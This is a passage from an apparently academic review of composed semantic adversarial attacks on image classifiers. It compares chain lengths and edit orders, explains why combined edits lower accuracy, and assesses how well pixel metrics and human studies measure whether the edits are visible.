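On CIFAR-10 the scheduled sequence fooled the standard network on at least 25 images in every 100 that the single-edit attacks had all left correct. Most of these errors must come from combining edits, though a few may come from the extra rounds, which could find a harmful setting of one edit that the single-edit test had missed. The ImageNet comparison is less decisive because hue edits alone succeed so often that the sum of the single-edit success rates is already high. For the noise-trained ImageNet network, that sum exceeds the sequence's measured success rate, so the comparison is inconclusive.

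The choice of edits can matter more than their number. On the noise-trained ImageNet network, a chain of hue, rotation and noise succeeded on 85.2% of images, about the same as a chain of all five edits other than noise. Replacing hue and rotation with brightness and contrast lowered the rate to 74.0%. The most effective combination also varies between networks. A noise-trained WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 was unusually sensitive to brightness and contrast. Combining those two edits with noise reduced its accuracy to 10.1%, compared with 19.8% for hue, rotation and noise.

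### Longer sequences without a shared limit

Volpi and Murino compared sequences of three and five edits on the same face detector with the same number of tests. The two extra edits raised the loss of accuracy from 9 points to 36 with random search, and from 17 points to 70 with evolutionary search. The loss grew about fourfold in both cases, although the sequence was only two-thirds longer.

The random-search result is especially useful for judging the effect of length. A larger space of sequences does not by itself make a random draw more likely to be harmful, so the lower accuracy means that very harmful sequences make up a larger share of five-edit sequences than of shorter ones. The evolutionary result is less precise, with a standard deviation of 13 points across the four sets of faces.

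The combined effect of these edits has no limit, and an attacker may repeat the same edit at any available strength, so changes can build up. If one use multiplied every pixel by 0.7, three uses would leave 34% of the original brightness and five would leave 17%. Volpi and Murino did not formally require that the content survive. They relied on simple colour changes and a suitable chain length to keep pictures recognisable, so going from three edits to five also loosened one of their safeguards. They noticed that the detector tended to fail when features such as the nose had faded or disappeared, and a person may make some of the same errors.

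Training can remove much of this vulnerability. A standard CIFAR-10 network kept 56.5% accuracy under the worst five-edit sequence that evolutionary search found. Networks trained on random five-edit sequences kept 86.2%, and networks trained on sequences that evolutionary search selected during training kept 91.3%. The GAT column in the ImageNet table shows a similar pattern. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss against the strength of each single edit and found flatter, lower curves for GAT than for the other networks. Each edit alone does little damage to a GAT network, and several together do much less than they do to the other networks.

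### Longer chains under one noise bound

Mao and colleagues tested chains of one, two, three, five and seven attacks. In all three of their settings, robust accuracy fell as the chain got longer. The drop was smallest for L₂-bounded noise and largest for unrestricted attacks such as fog, where long enough chains reduced accuracy to around zero.

The gains were small for noise with a bound on the largest change to any pixel. Across the seven hardened CIFAR-10 networks compared, a chain of three attacks was on average 1.0 points better than the best single attack. More computation can't explain the improvement, since the chain used 800 gradient evaluations per image and the single attack used 900. An ensemble of three attacks run separately, also with 800 evaluations, achieved a little under half the improvement.

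Chains gain more when their parts change the picture in different ways. In a motivating example from Mao and colleagues, a rotation and shift followed by one step of noise produced an error rate 26% higher than using whichever of the two worked better on each image. By contrast, several noise attacks under the same bound all search the same set of pictures, so a later attack can only improve the search within that set.

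The chains that the search selected also become weaker towards the end. The best chain of five had these parts:

| Position | Noise bound | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 | 50 |
| 2 | 8/255 | 25 |
| 3 | 6/255 | 100 |
| 4 | 2/255 | 25 |
| 5 | 1/255 | 1 |

The first two attacks target nine wrong labels in turn, so each of their steps takes nine gradient evaluations. Counted this way, the whole chain takes 801 evaluations, 26 of them in the last two attacks. In the chain of seven, the fifth attack had a bound of 3/255 and the sixth a bound of 1/255. The later positions were evidently of little use in the search. The search's score also penalised gradient steps, which favoured using few of them in these positions, and an evolutionary search has little to improve in a position that hardly affects the score.

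### Seven or eight edits against five

Sun and colleagues compared VCSP with CSP on five standard networks each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The VCSP sequence had seven edits for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They selected both sequences by a search on VGG19 and reused them on the other networks. CSP used hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast once each, starting in that order. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

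| Data and network | CSP, fixed | VCSP, fixed | CSP, scheduled | VCSP, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 77.7 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 70.9 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 44.5 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 73.5 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 53.0 | 70.9 | 79.4 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 88.4 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
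| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, GoogleNet | 70.9 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 97.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 84.1 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |

With a fixed order, VCSP raised the success rate by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on ImageNet. With scheduling, the gains shrank to 11 and 2. VCSP was faster in all 20 comparisons, and in 19 its images were closer to the originals in L₂ distance. The exception was DenseNet121 on ImageNet with scheduling, where the average distance was 87.05 for VCSP and 85.85 for CSP.

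VCSP succeeded less often in only one comparison, MobileNetV2 on ImageNet with scheduling, although Sun and colleagues write at one point that it had the higher rate on every target network. If the test set had 310 images, as the percentages in the paper suggest, the two rates correspond to 165 and 166 of 168 correctly classified images. VCSP's improvements for VGG19 and ResNet18 in the same mode also amount to one image each, and differences this small are no evidence for or against it.

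The comparison does not isolate the effect of chain length. To make it fair, Sun and colleagues tuned each edit with two gradient steps in CSP and one in VCSP, so CSP took ten steps in total and VCSP took seven or eight. VCSP therefore did not win by taking more gradient steps. But besides having more edits, VCSP repeated some of them under narrower limits, drew more random starting values and used a sequence optimised by a search, whereas CSP started from a default order.

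One step per edit might work better than two for edits that do the most harm at full strength, if a single step always jumps to one end of the range, as it may have done in the rotation test. Sun and colleagues did not check this for edits other than rotation.

Extra rounds of CSP helped more than extra edits. Scheduled CSP did at least as well as fixed VCSP on all ten networks and clearly better on the five CIFAR-10 networks. On VGG19, scheduled CSP had a success rate of 77.7%, compared with 67.7% for fixed VCSP. The scheduled attack took 381 seconds and VCSP took 46, so VCSP is still attractive when time is short. But an attacker with enough time could get the higher success rate from five edits without repeating any.

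Two smaller comparisons by Sun and colleagues come closer to testing length because they repeat edits instead of adding new kinds. On ImageNet, extending a sequence from three edits to five by using rotation and saturation twice raised the success rate from 23.8% to 35.5%. In their comparison of searches on the ImageNet network hardened by fast adversarial training, adding a second use of brightness, rotation and saturation to a five-edit sequence raised the success rate from 32.1% to 43.6%.

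The second comparison is the best evidence that repeating edits helps, because it keeps the first five edits in the same order. But it also halves the limits on three of those edits, and the number of steps per edit probably changed too. Rearranging the eight edits raised success by about as much as adding the three extra edits did.

VCSP also did better on networks with other defences. Sun and colleagues report gains of 5 to 10 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 networks hardened by GAT. On ImageNet, the gain over CSP was largest for GAT, at 15 to 20 points. They describe the gain against fast adversarial training as slight. This is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gap in the comparison above, unless CSP's default order was much stronger on that network than the order their search selected.

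### Why more edits can help

A simple model separates the effect of a new kind of edit from that of a repeated one. Call the margin m the amount by which the classifier's score for the correct label exceeds the next highest score. The label becomes wrong when the margin falls below zero. Suppose that each edit j has a limit from −a_j to a_j, and that changing its parameter by one unit changes the margin by g_j, whatever the other edits do. The attacker can then lower the margin by at most

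$$\sum_j |g_j|\,a_j,$$

and succeeds if this sum exceeds m. Take an image with a margin of 1, and suppose hue can lower it by 0.5, rotation by 0.3 and brightness by 0.3. No single edit is enough, and neither is any pair, but all three together lower it by 1.1 and produce an error.

This explains why contrast does more harm after four other edits than on a clean image. The earlier edits have used up most of the margin on many images, so a weak edit can use up the rest. It also explains why the chain can succeed on images where each edit alone fails.

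The same model predicts no benefit from repetition. If an attacker uses an edit r times and divides its limit by r, the total effect is

$$r\cdot |g_j|\cdot\frac{a_j}{r}=|g_j|\,a_j,$$

exactly what a single use could achieve. Any gain from repeating an edit must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as a better search, the order of the edits, clipping or the way one edit changes the effect of another.

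Joshi and colleagues directly studied the effect of the number of free parameters, using generative networks that change attributes of a face. They compared networks with one adjustable attribute, networks with several, and a cascade of single-attribute networks, each editing the output of the one before. Attacks became more effective as the number of attributes grew, and a theoretical analysis of a simplified model supported this result. But more nonlinear transformations made attacks weaker, which surprised the researchers. A longer cascade usually adds both parameters and nonlinearity, so the two effects can counteract each other.

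Extra parameters help an attack only if the search can find good settings for them. Hsiung and colleagues found that a longer chain could do worse than one of its edits alone when they tuned all parameters at once. Noise alone fooled the standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 on 100% of images. Adding five more edits in random order and tuning everything together lowered the success rate to 80.7%. The attacker could have matched noise alone by leaving the five edits at settings that change nothing, but the search didn't find such settings on every image. When they tuned the edits one at a time, the rate stayed at 100%.

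Sun and colleagues' own explanation is that each edit receives a fresh random starting value. The rotation test gave this little support, but the scheduled results fit it better. Further rounds give CSP more starts, and VCSP's advantage on CIFAR-10 fell from 18 points to 11. But further rounds also give CSP better orders, so the smaller gap could equally mean that the fixed CSP sequence had a poor order.

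Neither Sun and colleagues nor Hsiung and colleagues compared a longer sequence of edits with a five-edit sequence restarted enough times to try as many images.

Mao and colleagues suggest that an early attack makes a later attack easier by moving the picture close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels. This goes a little further than the margin model, because the later attack benefits both from the smaller margin and from computing its gradient on the altered picture, where it may find a more useful direction.

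The pairs of noise and one semantic edit that Hsiung and colleagues tested in both orders help to separate these effects. If two attacks with success rates a and b worked independently, an attacker who tried both would succeed at the rate

$$1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

On the noise-trained ImageNet network, noise alone succeeded on 46.3% of images and hue alone on 39.9%. If the two succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on 67.7% of images. Hue followed by noise succeeded on 72.3%, while noise followed by hue succeeded on 64.6%. Saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast show the same pattern. Combining one of these edits with noise therefore works better than two independent attempts would, but only when the noise comes last.

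No published experiment on the five semantic edits measures the margin after each edit. Such measurements would show whether successful sequences approach the boundary gradually or cross it with one lucky setting, and whether repeating an edit lowers the margin further or only undoes a poor first setting.

### Where the gains level off

On the standard ImageNet network, saturation lowered robust accuracy by 5 percentage points, rotation by 12, brightness by 8 and contrast by 5. The losses shrank after the third edit partly because fewer images were left to fool. As a share of those images, the losses were 10%, 27%, 23% and 18%. On the network hardened by fast adversarial training, each of the last three edits removed 45% to 49% of the remaining correct answers. The experiment therefore shows no clear point at which adding another kind of edit stops helping the attack.

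The shape of such a curve depends on the order of the edits. Hsiung and colleagues began with hue, by far the most harmful of the five edits, so the largest drop occurred at length one. If they had added hue last, the curve would probably have steepened at the end.

The effect of repeated edits must level off, since their combined limit stays constant, but Sun and colleagues don't show where this happens. They capped the length at eight, and the two longest sequences they report both have eight edits. The results were identical whether they let the neighbourhood search append up to five or up to seven edits per call. This doesn't show whether returns diminish either, because a sequence that already has five edits can take only three more.

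Their ImageNet results also leave little room for improvement, because scheduled CSP already succeeded on 93.5% to 99.5% of images. A network that is harder to attack would show the effect of length better. The evidence that success levels off is stronger for noise under a fixed bound, where going from one attack to three added about a point and the search allocated almost nothing to the fourth and fifth.

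### Edits used only to compute noise

Some attacks edit the picture while computing the adversarial noise but leave those edits out of the finished picture. They usually aim for transfer, which means that noise computed on a substitute model with available gradients also fools the target model. Noise fitted too closely to the substitute often fails on the target, so the attacker edits several copies of the noisy picture and looks for noise that raises the loss on all of them.

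For K edited copies and noise ν with a bound of ε on each colour value, one step is

$$\nu\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\nu+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{\nu}L\big(F(T_k(x+\nu)),y\big)\Big)\Big).$$

Each T_k is an edit or a sequence of edits, and the finished picture is x + ν. If T_k rotates a copy by 10 degrees, the attacker computes the gradient on the rotated copy and then discards that copy. Hsiung and colleagues cite an attack of this type by Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2022), which uses different image transformations to improve transfer.

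Here, a longer T_k cannot make the finished picture look more heavily edited, because the bound on the noise stays the same. It can make the copies more varied, but it can also make them so unlike the original that their gradients no longer help. An attacker can also get variety without long sequences by drawing one edit at random for each copy. With five edits to choose from, single draws give five kinds of copy, and ordered pairs with repetition give 25, ignoring differences in edit strength. Pairs could therefore improve results by making the copies more varied rather than by stacking edits, so an experiment on length would have to hold variety constant.

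Mao and colleagues tested whether chains of noise attacks, whose changes remain in the picture, transfer between networks. They computed the noise on one of three hardened CIFAR-10 networks and tried it on another, covering all six source-target pairs. Chains with three positions lowered the target's accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than the best single attack, but only 0.25 points more than an ensemble. For one pair, the ensemble was slightly better. For transfer from VGG16 to ResNet50, the search filled the middle position with an operation that does nothing, so the chain contained only two attacks.

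## How visible composed edits are and how visibility is measured

Longer sequences of edits fool classifiers more often, but an attacker gains little if anyone who looks at the picture can see the tampering. Papers on composed edits mostly measure visibility with a number computed from the pixels, and that number can differ widely from how visible the edits are to people.

### Noticing, naturalness and the label

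Visibility covers three questions: whether a viewer comparing the edited image with the original would notice a change, whether the edited image looks natural to someone who has never seen the original, and whether a person would still give it the same label.

A sequence of edits can pass one of these tests and fail another. If an attacker rotates a street photo by 8 degrees and darkens it a little, anyone who compares it with the original will spot the change, but on its own it looks like a hasty snapshot. A dog with blue fur is still a dog, though nobody would take the picture for an ordinary photo. An edited picture can also look natural but no longer match its label. For example, ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green. A hue shift of less than a quarter of the colour wheel turns the apple red, and against a white background the result is a convincing photo of another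 variety. A classifier that stops answering "Granny Smith" is then right, but its answer still counts as an error.

In *SPAT* (2023), Swain, Kumar and colleagues call an adversarial example invalid if it looks like the new class to a person. They ran into this problem when they added noise to a compressed code of the image instead of to its pixels, because a small change to the code could turn one digit into another. They found that only one of four earlier works with similar methods reported the problem.

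*SCOOTER*, the framework for judging attacked images with human viewers, builds the label and the appearance into its definition of an adversarial example. People must give the original x and the attacked image x′ the same label, the classifier must get x′ wrong, and the human ratings R of how real the images look must satisfy

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta$$

for a small tolerance Δ. The framework calls this last condition imperceptibility, but it concerns naturalness. Viewers rate single pictures without the original next to them, so an 8-degree tilt could pass if ordinary photos in the collection are often tilted too.

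### L2 distance and the striped picture

L2 distance compares two pictures pixel by pixel, so it depends heavily on where things are. Take a 32-by-32 picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and move the pattern one pixel to the right. Every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel black. All 3,072 colour values change by 1, and the distance is

$$\sqrt{3072\times 1^2}\approx 55.4,$$

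the largest possible for a picture of this size. A viewer sees the same stripes. If someone instead wipes out the stripes and paints the whole picture mid-grey, every value changes by only 0.5 and the distance is 27.7. By this measure, the picture without any stripes is twice as close to the original as the shifted one.

The effect is weaker for coarser patterns. With stripes four pixels wide, the shift changes a quarter of the columns, and the distance falls to 27.7. Rotation likewise produces a large distance in grass or fur and almost none in a clear sky. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives small rotations as its example of changes that people overlook despite a large pixel distance.

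Without clipping, a brightness shift of 0.2 gives an L2 distance of 0.2 × 55.4 ≈ 11.1 for any picture. For a hue shift, the distance depends on how strong the colours are, and a grey pixel does not change at all. If the hue moves halfway round the wheel, a typical light skin colour with red at 0.8, green at 0.6 and blue at 0.5 becomes 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The skin turns blue, but the distance over a whole picture of this colour is 13.9, not much more than for the brightness shift.

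Some papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. On a colour scale from 0 to 1 it is

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared change}),$$

so it only restates L2 distance on another scale, with higher values for closer pictures. In *Almost for Free* (2026), an attack with small convolutional filters, the researchers fixed the PSNR at 20 or 30 and inspected the results themselves. They judged the pictures at 30 imperceptible to the human eye and saw some blurring at 20. A PSNR of 30 corresponds to a typical change of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and 20 to about 25. The average distances of 12 to 15 that Sun and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 correspond to a PSNR of about 11 to 13. That alone doesn't make their pictures worse, since the edits are of a different kind.

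### Structural similarity and learned distances

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. With μ for the mean brightness in a window, σ² for its variance and σ_xy for the covariance between the two windows, the score is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

The first factor in each bracketed pair compares brightness, and the second compares the pattern of light and dark. The tiny constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and a picture's score is the average over its windows.

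A uniform brightness shift doesn't change the pattern, so it lowers only the brightness part of SSIM. The penalty is larger in dark areas. Raising a window's mean from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a score of about 0.95, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 gives 0.6. Many programs compute SSIM on greyscale versions of the pictures, which can hide a change of hue. The skin colour above and its blue counterpart both convert to a grey of 0.65 with the usual weights for red, green and blue.

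The table gives both measures for the worked cases, each filling a 32-by-32 picture.

| Change | L2 distance | SSIM on greyscale | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour brightened by 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.96 | Lighter skin |
| Skin colour moved halfway round the wheel | 13.9 | 1.00 | Blue skin |
| Fine stripes moved by one pixel | 55.4 | −1.00 | The same stripes |
| Fine stripes replaced by mid-grey | 27.7 | 0.00 | No stripes |

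SSIM does no better than L2 on the stripes. The shifted picture is dark wherever the original is light, so the covariance in each window is as negative as it can be and the shifted picture gets the lowest possible score.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces the pixels with the internal activations of a trained neural network. It feeds both pictures through the network, takes the differences between their activations at several layers, and adds up the squares:

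$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi_{l,p}(x)-\phi_{l,p}(x')\big)\big\|^2.$$

Here φ_{l,p} denotes the normalised activations of layer l at position p, N_l is the number of positions, and w_l are weights fitted to human judgements of which pictures look alike. Swain and colleagues chose LPIPS as their measure because they consider it close to human perception.

No simple rule predicts how LPIPS responds to changes in hue, brightness or rotation, because the response depends on what the network has learned. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) tested the leading metrics of this type on rotation, shifts, scaling and changes in the colour of the light. The researchers measured how large each change must be before people notice it, then converted each metric's output to a common scale to find its threshold. None of the metrics had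 thresholds similar to those of people.

An attacker can also exploit a learned metric directly. *E-LPIPS* (2019) introduces a variant of LPIPS that averages the distance over many random transformations of the images. Its experiments searched for images that stay at a fixed LPIPS distance from the original while moving as far from it as possible. With ordinary LPIPS, the resulting images looked wildly different from the original and were 15 to 16 times as far from it in L2 as a reference image at the same LPIPS distance. With the variant, the factor was 3. The paper also found small visual changes that produce a huge LPIPS distance.

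Ghildyal (2023), *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, started with two distorted versions of a picture and made invisible changes to the one that a metric ranked closer to the original, until the metric ranked the other one closer. This worked on every metric in the study. Slight pixel displacements optimised against LPIPS also fooled other metrics. *R-LPIPS* (2023) attributes the weakness to the deep features these metrics use, which are as sensitive to adversarial changes as those of any other network.

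An attacker has far less room for such tricks with five one-parameter edits than with free pixel noise. But LPIPS is also a flawed way to judge these attacks because its network is an image classifier much like the targets. An edit that shifts a classifier's features enough to change the label will often shift the features inside LPIPS too, whether or not a person can see the edit, so the visibility score and the success rate are not independent.

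### Are VCSP pictures more natural?

Sun and colleagues write that a lower L2 distance means better naturalness, and conclude that their variable-length sequences produce more natural pictures than CSP does. They also offer a row of sample pictures that they judged themselves.

On CIFAR-10, VCSP reduced the average distance only slightly. With a fixed order, the reduction was between 0.1% and 4%, depending on the network. For ResNet18, the average fell from 13.13 to 13.12, a difference too small to see. Both values correspond to a typical change of about 60 on the 0–255 scale. With scheduling, the reduction was 7% to 8%.

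The reductions on ImageNet were larger, at 11% to 36% with a fixed order. With scheduling, the changes ranged from a 24% reduction for MobileNetV2 to an increase of about 1% for DenseNet121.

Part of the ImageNet reduction may come from pictures that needed no attack. With a fixed order of edits, the average distance for VCSP rises with the network's clean accuracy, from 53.8 for MobileNetV2 (54.2% accurate) to 80.6 for DenseNet121 (75.2%). This would be expected if the attack stops almost at once on pictures that the network already gets wrong, which made up between a quarter and almost half of the test pictures. In the procedure of Hsiung and colleagues, such a picture usually keeps only the random starting value of the first edit. For VCSP, this is a brightness shift of at most 0.1, since brightness occurs twice in the sequence. For CSP, it is a hue shift anywhere within the full range.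 If Sun and colleagues kept this procedure, the difference between their averages partly reflects the difference between a small brightness shift and a random hue shift. Averaging only over pictures on which both attacks fool the network would avoid the problem.

The most serious objection to the claim concerns hue. Its limit spans the whole colour wheel, so the attack may turn a blue sky orange. None of the published VCSP sequences repeats hue, so hue keeps this full range, as in CSP. VCSP restricts rotation, saturation and brightness, whose limits were already moderate, but not hue, which is the edit most likely to produce a picture that doesn't look like a real photograph.

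When the kind of edit stays the same, a smaller change is usually harder to see. A rotation of 4 degrees is less conspicuous than one of 10, and L2 distance ranks the two correctly. When repeated rotations partly cancel, the picture probably looks closer to the original. L2 distance becomes unreliable when it is used to compare different mixes of edits, such as those in CSP and VCSP.

### Picking one sequence from the Pareto front

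A search with two goals produces a front, which is a set of compromises between them. Sun and colleagues chose one solution from the final front by hand, but their neighbourhood search selects solutions using the sum of robust accuracy and λ times L2 distance.

The weight λ sets how many points of accuracy the attacker will give up to bring the picture one unit closer to the original. In the table, λ = 1 for the four sequences on the Pareto front in the earlier example.

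| Sequence | Robust accuracy (%) | L2 distance | Score with accuracy in per cent | Score with accuracy as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 36 | 16.20 |
| B | 24 | 14 | 38 | 14.24 |
| C | 26 | 13 | 39 | 13.26 |
| D | 40 | 12 | 52 | 12.40 |

The formula ranks A, the strongest attack, first if robust accuracy is expressed as a percentage, and D, the mildest and weakest, first if it is expressed as a fraction. Sun and colleagues define robust accuracy as a fraction, so the second reading is the literal one. With percentages, A ranks first for any λ below 2, C between 2 and 14, and D above 14.

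No weight makes B the single best choice, because B lies on the straight line between A and C. An attacker who wants a sequence like B can instead limit one goal and optimise the other. For example, choosing the lowest accuracy with a distance of at most 14 selects B. A limit is also easier to justify than a weight, because readers can judge whether a distance of 14 is acceptable, while a λ of 1 means little. Neither a limit nor a weight helps if distance is the wrong measure of what people see.

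When an attack has more freedom than five edits allow, optimising a combined score can also lead it to succeed by degrading the picture. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often happened with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, when the score was a weighted sum of similarity and attack strength. The paper's method therefore separates the two goals. It first adapts the generator to reproduce the original picture reliably, and only then searches for changes that fool the classifier.

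### Limits that researchers set by hand

Volpi and Murino distinguish changes that preserve the content from changes that nobody can tell from the original, and they aim only for the first. They write down the condition that their search ought to meet. For an ideal judge O who always knows the right label, every image x and every sequence T should satisfy

$$O(x)=O(T(x)).$$

They rely on colour edits and short sequences instead of enforcing an explicit constraint, which they leave to later work. Not all of the edits are mild. Besides contrast and brightness, they include conversion to greyscale and "solarize", which inverts the bright pixels as in a photographic negative. Enforcing the constraint would require people to relabel pictures for thousands of candidates, which is impractical. Checking only the winning sequence on a few hundred pictures would take little work and would show how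 many of the apparent errors are real.

Baia and colleagues rely on familiarity. People see photo filters on social media every day, so a filtered picture does not arouse suspicion even if the filter is plain to see. This is an argument about naturalness, and a reasonable one as long as the filters stay gentle. To keep them so, each filter has a strength s between 0 and 1 that blends the filtered picture x* with the original x:

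$$(1-s)\,x+s\,x^{*}.$$

Blending a filtered image with the original at strength s moves every pixel a fraction s of the way to its filtered value. This multiplies the L2 distance from the original by exactly s. For example, if a filter raises a pixel from 0.3 to 0.7, a strength of 0.4 puts it at 0.46. Blending suits colour filters, but a blended rotation would look like a double exposure. Baia and colleagues themselves checked the quality of sample pictures, then set the range of each filter's parameters.

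Baia and colleagues' search rewards attacks for succeeding and for evading an automatic detector, but not for how the picture looks to a person. The detector reacts to statistical traces in the network's output, so it might miss garish colours but catch faint noise. They suggest adding a measure of image quality as a third goal in future work.

### Asking people

The most direct way to measure whether an edit is visible is to ask people, but the result depends on which answers they can choose from. In the study for *IAP* (2025), an attack that confines its noise to a small patch, 28 people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of a clean and an attacked picture. They could choose the left one, the right one, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They found the attacked picture in 4.2% of the pairs, compared with 94.5% for an older patch attack. Random guessing among the four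 answers would be right 25% of the time, so the figure is low mostly because people often answered "both clean". If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have given 50%.

*SCOOTER* recruited 346 people online to rate pictures one at a time. They first had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each person then rated 50 real ImageNet photos and 50 attacked ones, all randomly selected, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further pictures served as attention checks.

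To test whether attacked pictures pass for real ones, the researchers used an equivalence test, which supports that conclusion only if the data show that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differ by less than 0.2. The usual significance test is unsuitable here, since it can fail to find a difference simply because a study is small or its participants are careless. To set the 0.2 margin, the researchers simulated many smaller studies by drawing random subsets of the participants in each of their first three experiments, and used the largest range they saw in the average rating of real photos.

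All six attacks failed against a ResNet-50 hardened against pixel noise. Three of them change colours. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack changes hue and saturation, cAdv recolours parts of a picture with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) draws new colours for each region from those of real scenes. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models.

| Attack | Attack success rate (%) | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
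|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. The first row is the closest thing to human evidence on composed semantic edits, because that attack chains a hue shift with a saturation shift and lets hue range over the whole wheel, as CSP does. People were fairly confident in recognising its pictures as modified. CSP limits saturation much more tightly, so its edits might be harder to notice, though the hue shift alone could make them visible.

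The ratings probably overstate what a casual viewer would notice. The participants knew that some pictures were modified and had just practised finding them, and they rated even the real photos only about 0.9 out of 2. An attacker also has to use stronger edits against a hardened target.

The table suggests that more successful attacks are also more visible, although *SCOOTER* concludes that success against the classifier does not correlate with imperceptibility. The most successful attack has the largest gap and the least successful has the smallest, and the rank correlation between success and gap is 0.7. These figures fit the trade-off that Swain and colleagues and many others assume, but six attacks are too few to settle the question.

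The study also compared automated measures with the human ratings. A combined score from eight of them ranked NCF first, although people found its pictures the most obviously modified. Sample size may explain part of this reversal. Several of the eight measures compare whole collections of pictures, and one, the Fréchet distance, tends to be too high for small collections. NCF had about 2,700 successful pictures to compare, while AdvPP had only about 240.

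Comparing picture by picture avoids that problem, but the results were also discouraging. Of 15 measures that compare an attacked picture with its original, TOPIQ, a learned quality score, had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings for the hue and saturation attack, at 0.46. SSIM had the lowest, at 0.07, unsurprisingly, since a change of hue can leave the SSIM score almost unchanged. No measure worked well for all six attacks, and for cAdv and AdvPP even the highest correlation was below 0.2.

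GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from 2024, did somewhat better as a first filter. When it rated single pictures on the same scale, it gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the pictures from four attacks, but to only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP. It could replace human raters for crude attacks, but not for subtle ones.

Newer attacks still rely on automated measures. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts a diffusion attack to the coarse, low-frequency part of the image's internal code, because changes to fine detail leave visible artefacts. It uses LPIPS to compare the attack's visibility with that of DiffAttack and ACA. In *SCOOTER*, people recognised images from both of those attacks as modified, so a lower LPIPS distance than theirs is only weak evidence that an attack is hard to notice unless human ratings confirm it.

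### The effect of length on what people see

No published study appears to have measured how the number of edits in a sequence affects what people notice. Baia and colleagues compared sequences of three, four and five filters, but only for attack success.

L2 distance is a poor substitute here, because it need not grow with the number of edits. Darkening a pixel of 0.6 by 0.2 and then raising the contrast by 30% gives 0.52, a change of 0.08. The darkening alone would have changed it by 0.2 and the contrast edit alone by 0.18. A viewer may react differently, since every additional kind of edit offers another clue, such as a tilted horizon or an odd skin colour. If a viewer had a 20% chance of noticing each of five edits, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one would be

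$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

In practice, the visibility of one edit depends on the others. Darkening a picture can hide a strange hue, but a hue that is still noticeable can make a viewer look more closely at the rest of the picture.

Jordan and colleagues give the best argument that combining attacks need not make them more visible. They compared combinations of different kinds of change with each kind alone, using LPIPS and SSIM to measure distortion. The combined attacks caused far more errors at the same measured distortion. An attacker can apparently make several small changes instead of one strong one. But the result depends on the two measures, and both can misjudge recolouring and rotation. CSP also works differently, because each of its edits keeps its full limit however many others are added.

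*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people whether pictures had been altered, using a clean version of each picture and versions with four strengths of pixel noise. The same design could test chain length by replacing the four strengths with sequences of one, three, five and eight edits. Each participant should see only one version of a picture, to prevent comparisons. The pictures should include failed attacks, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label makes fewer edits to pictures that are easier to attack. A *SCOOTER* study with 50 participants costs about £215, so testing the four lengths and a clean baseline separately would cost little more than £1,000.

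## What composed attacks show about robustness benchmarks

A robustness benchmark runs the same attacks against many classifiers and ranks the classifiers by how often they still give the right label. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the usual reference for hardened image classifiers. Its standard test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four noise attacks. In 2022, Hsiung and colleagues objected that RobustBench had scored more than 120 models under norm-bounded noise and common image corruptions, but not under semantic edits or sequences of them.

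Composed attacks reduce the accuracy of the same classifiers much further. Whether this makes the published scores wrong depends on which images each attack is allowed to produce.

### Upper limits and nested sets of pictures

Write C(x) for the set of all pictures that an attacker may make from x. The worst-case accuracy over N test images is

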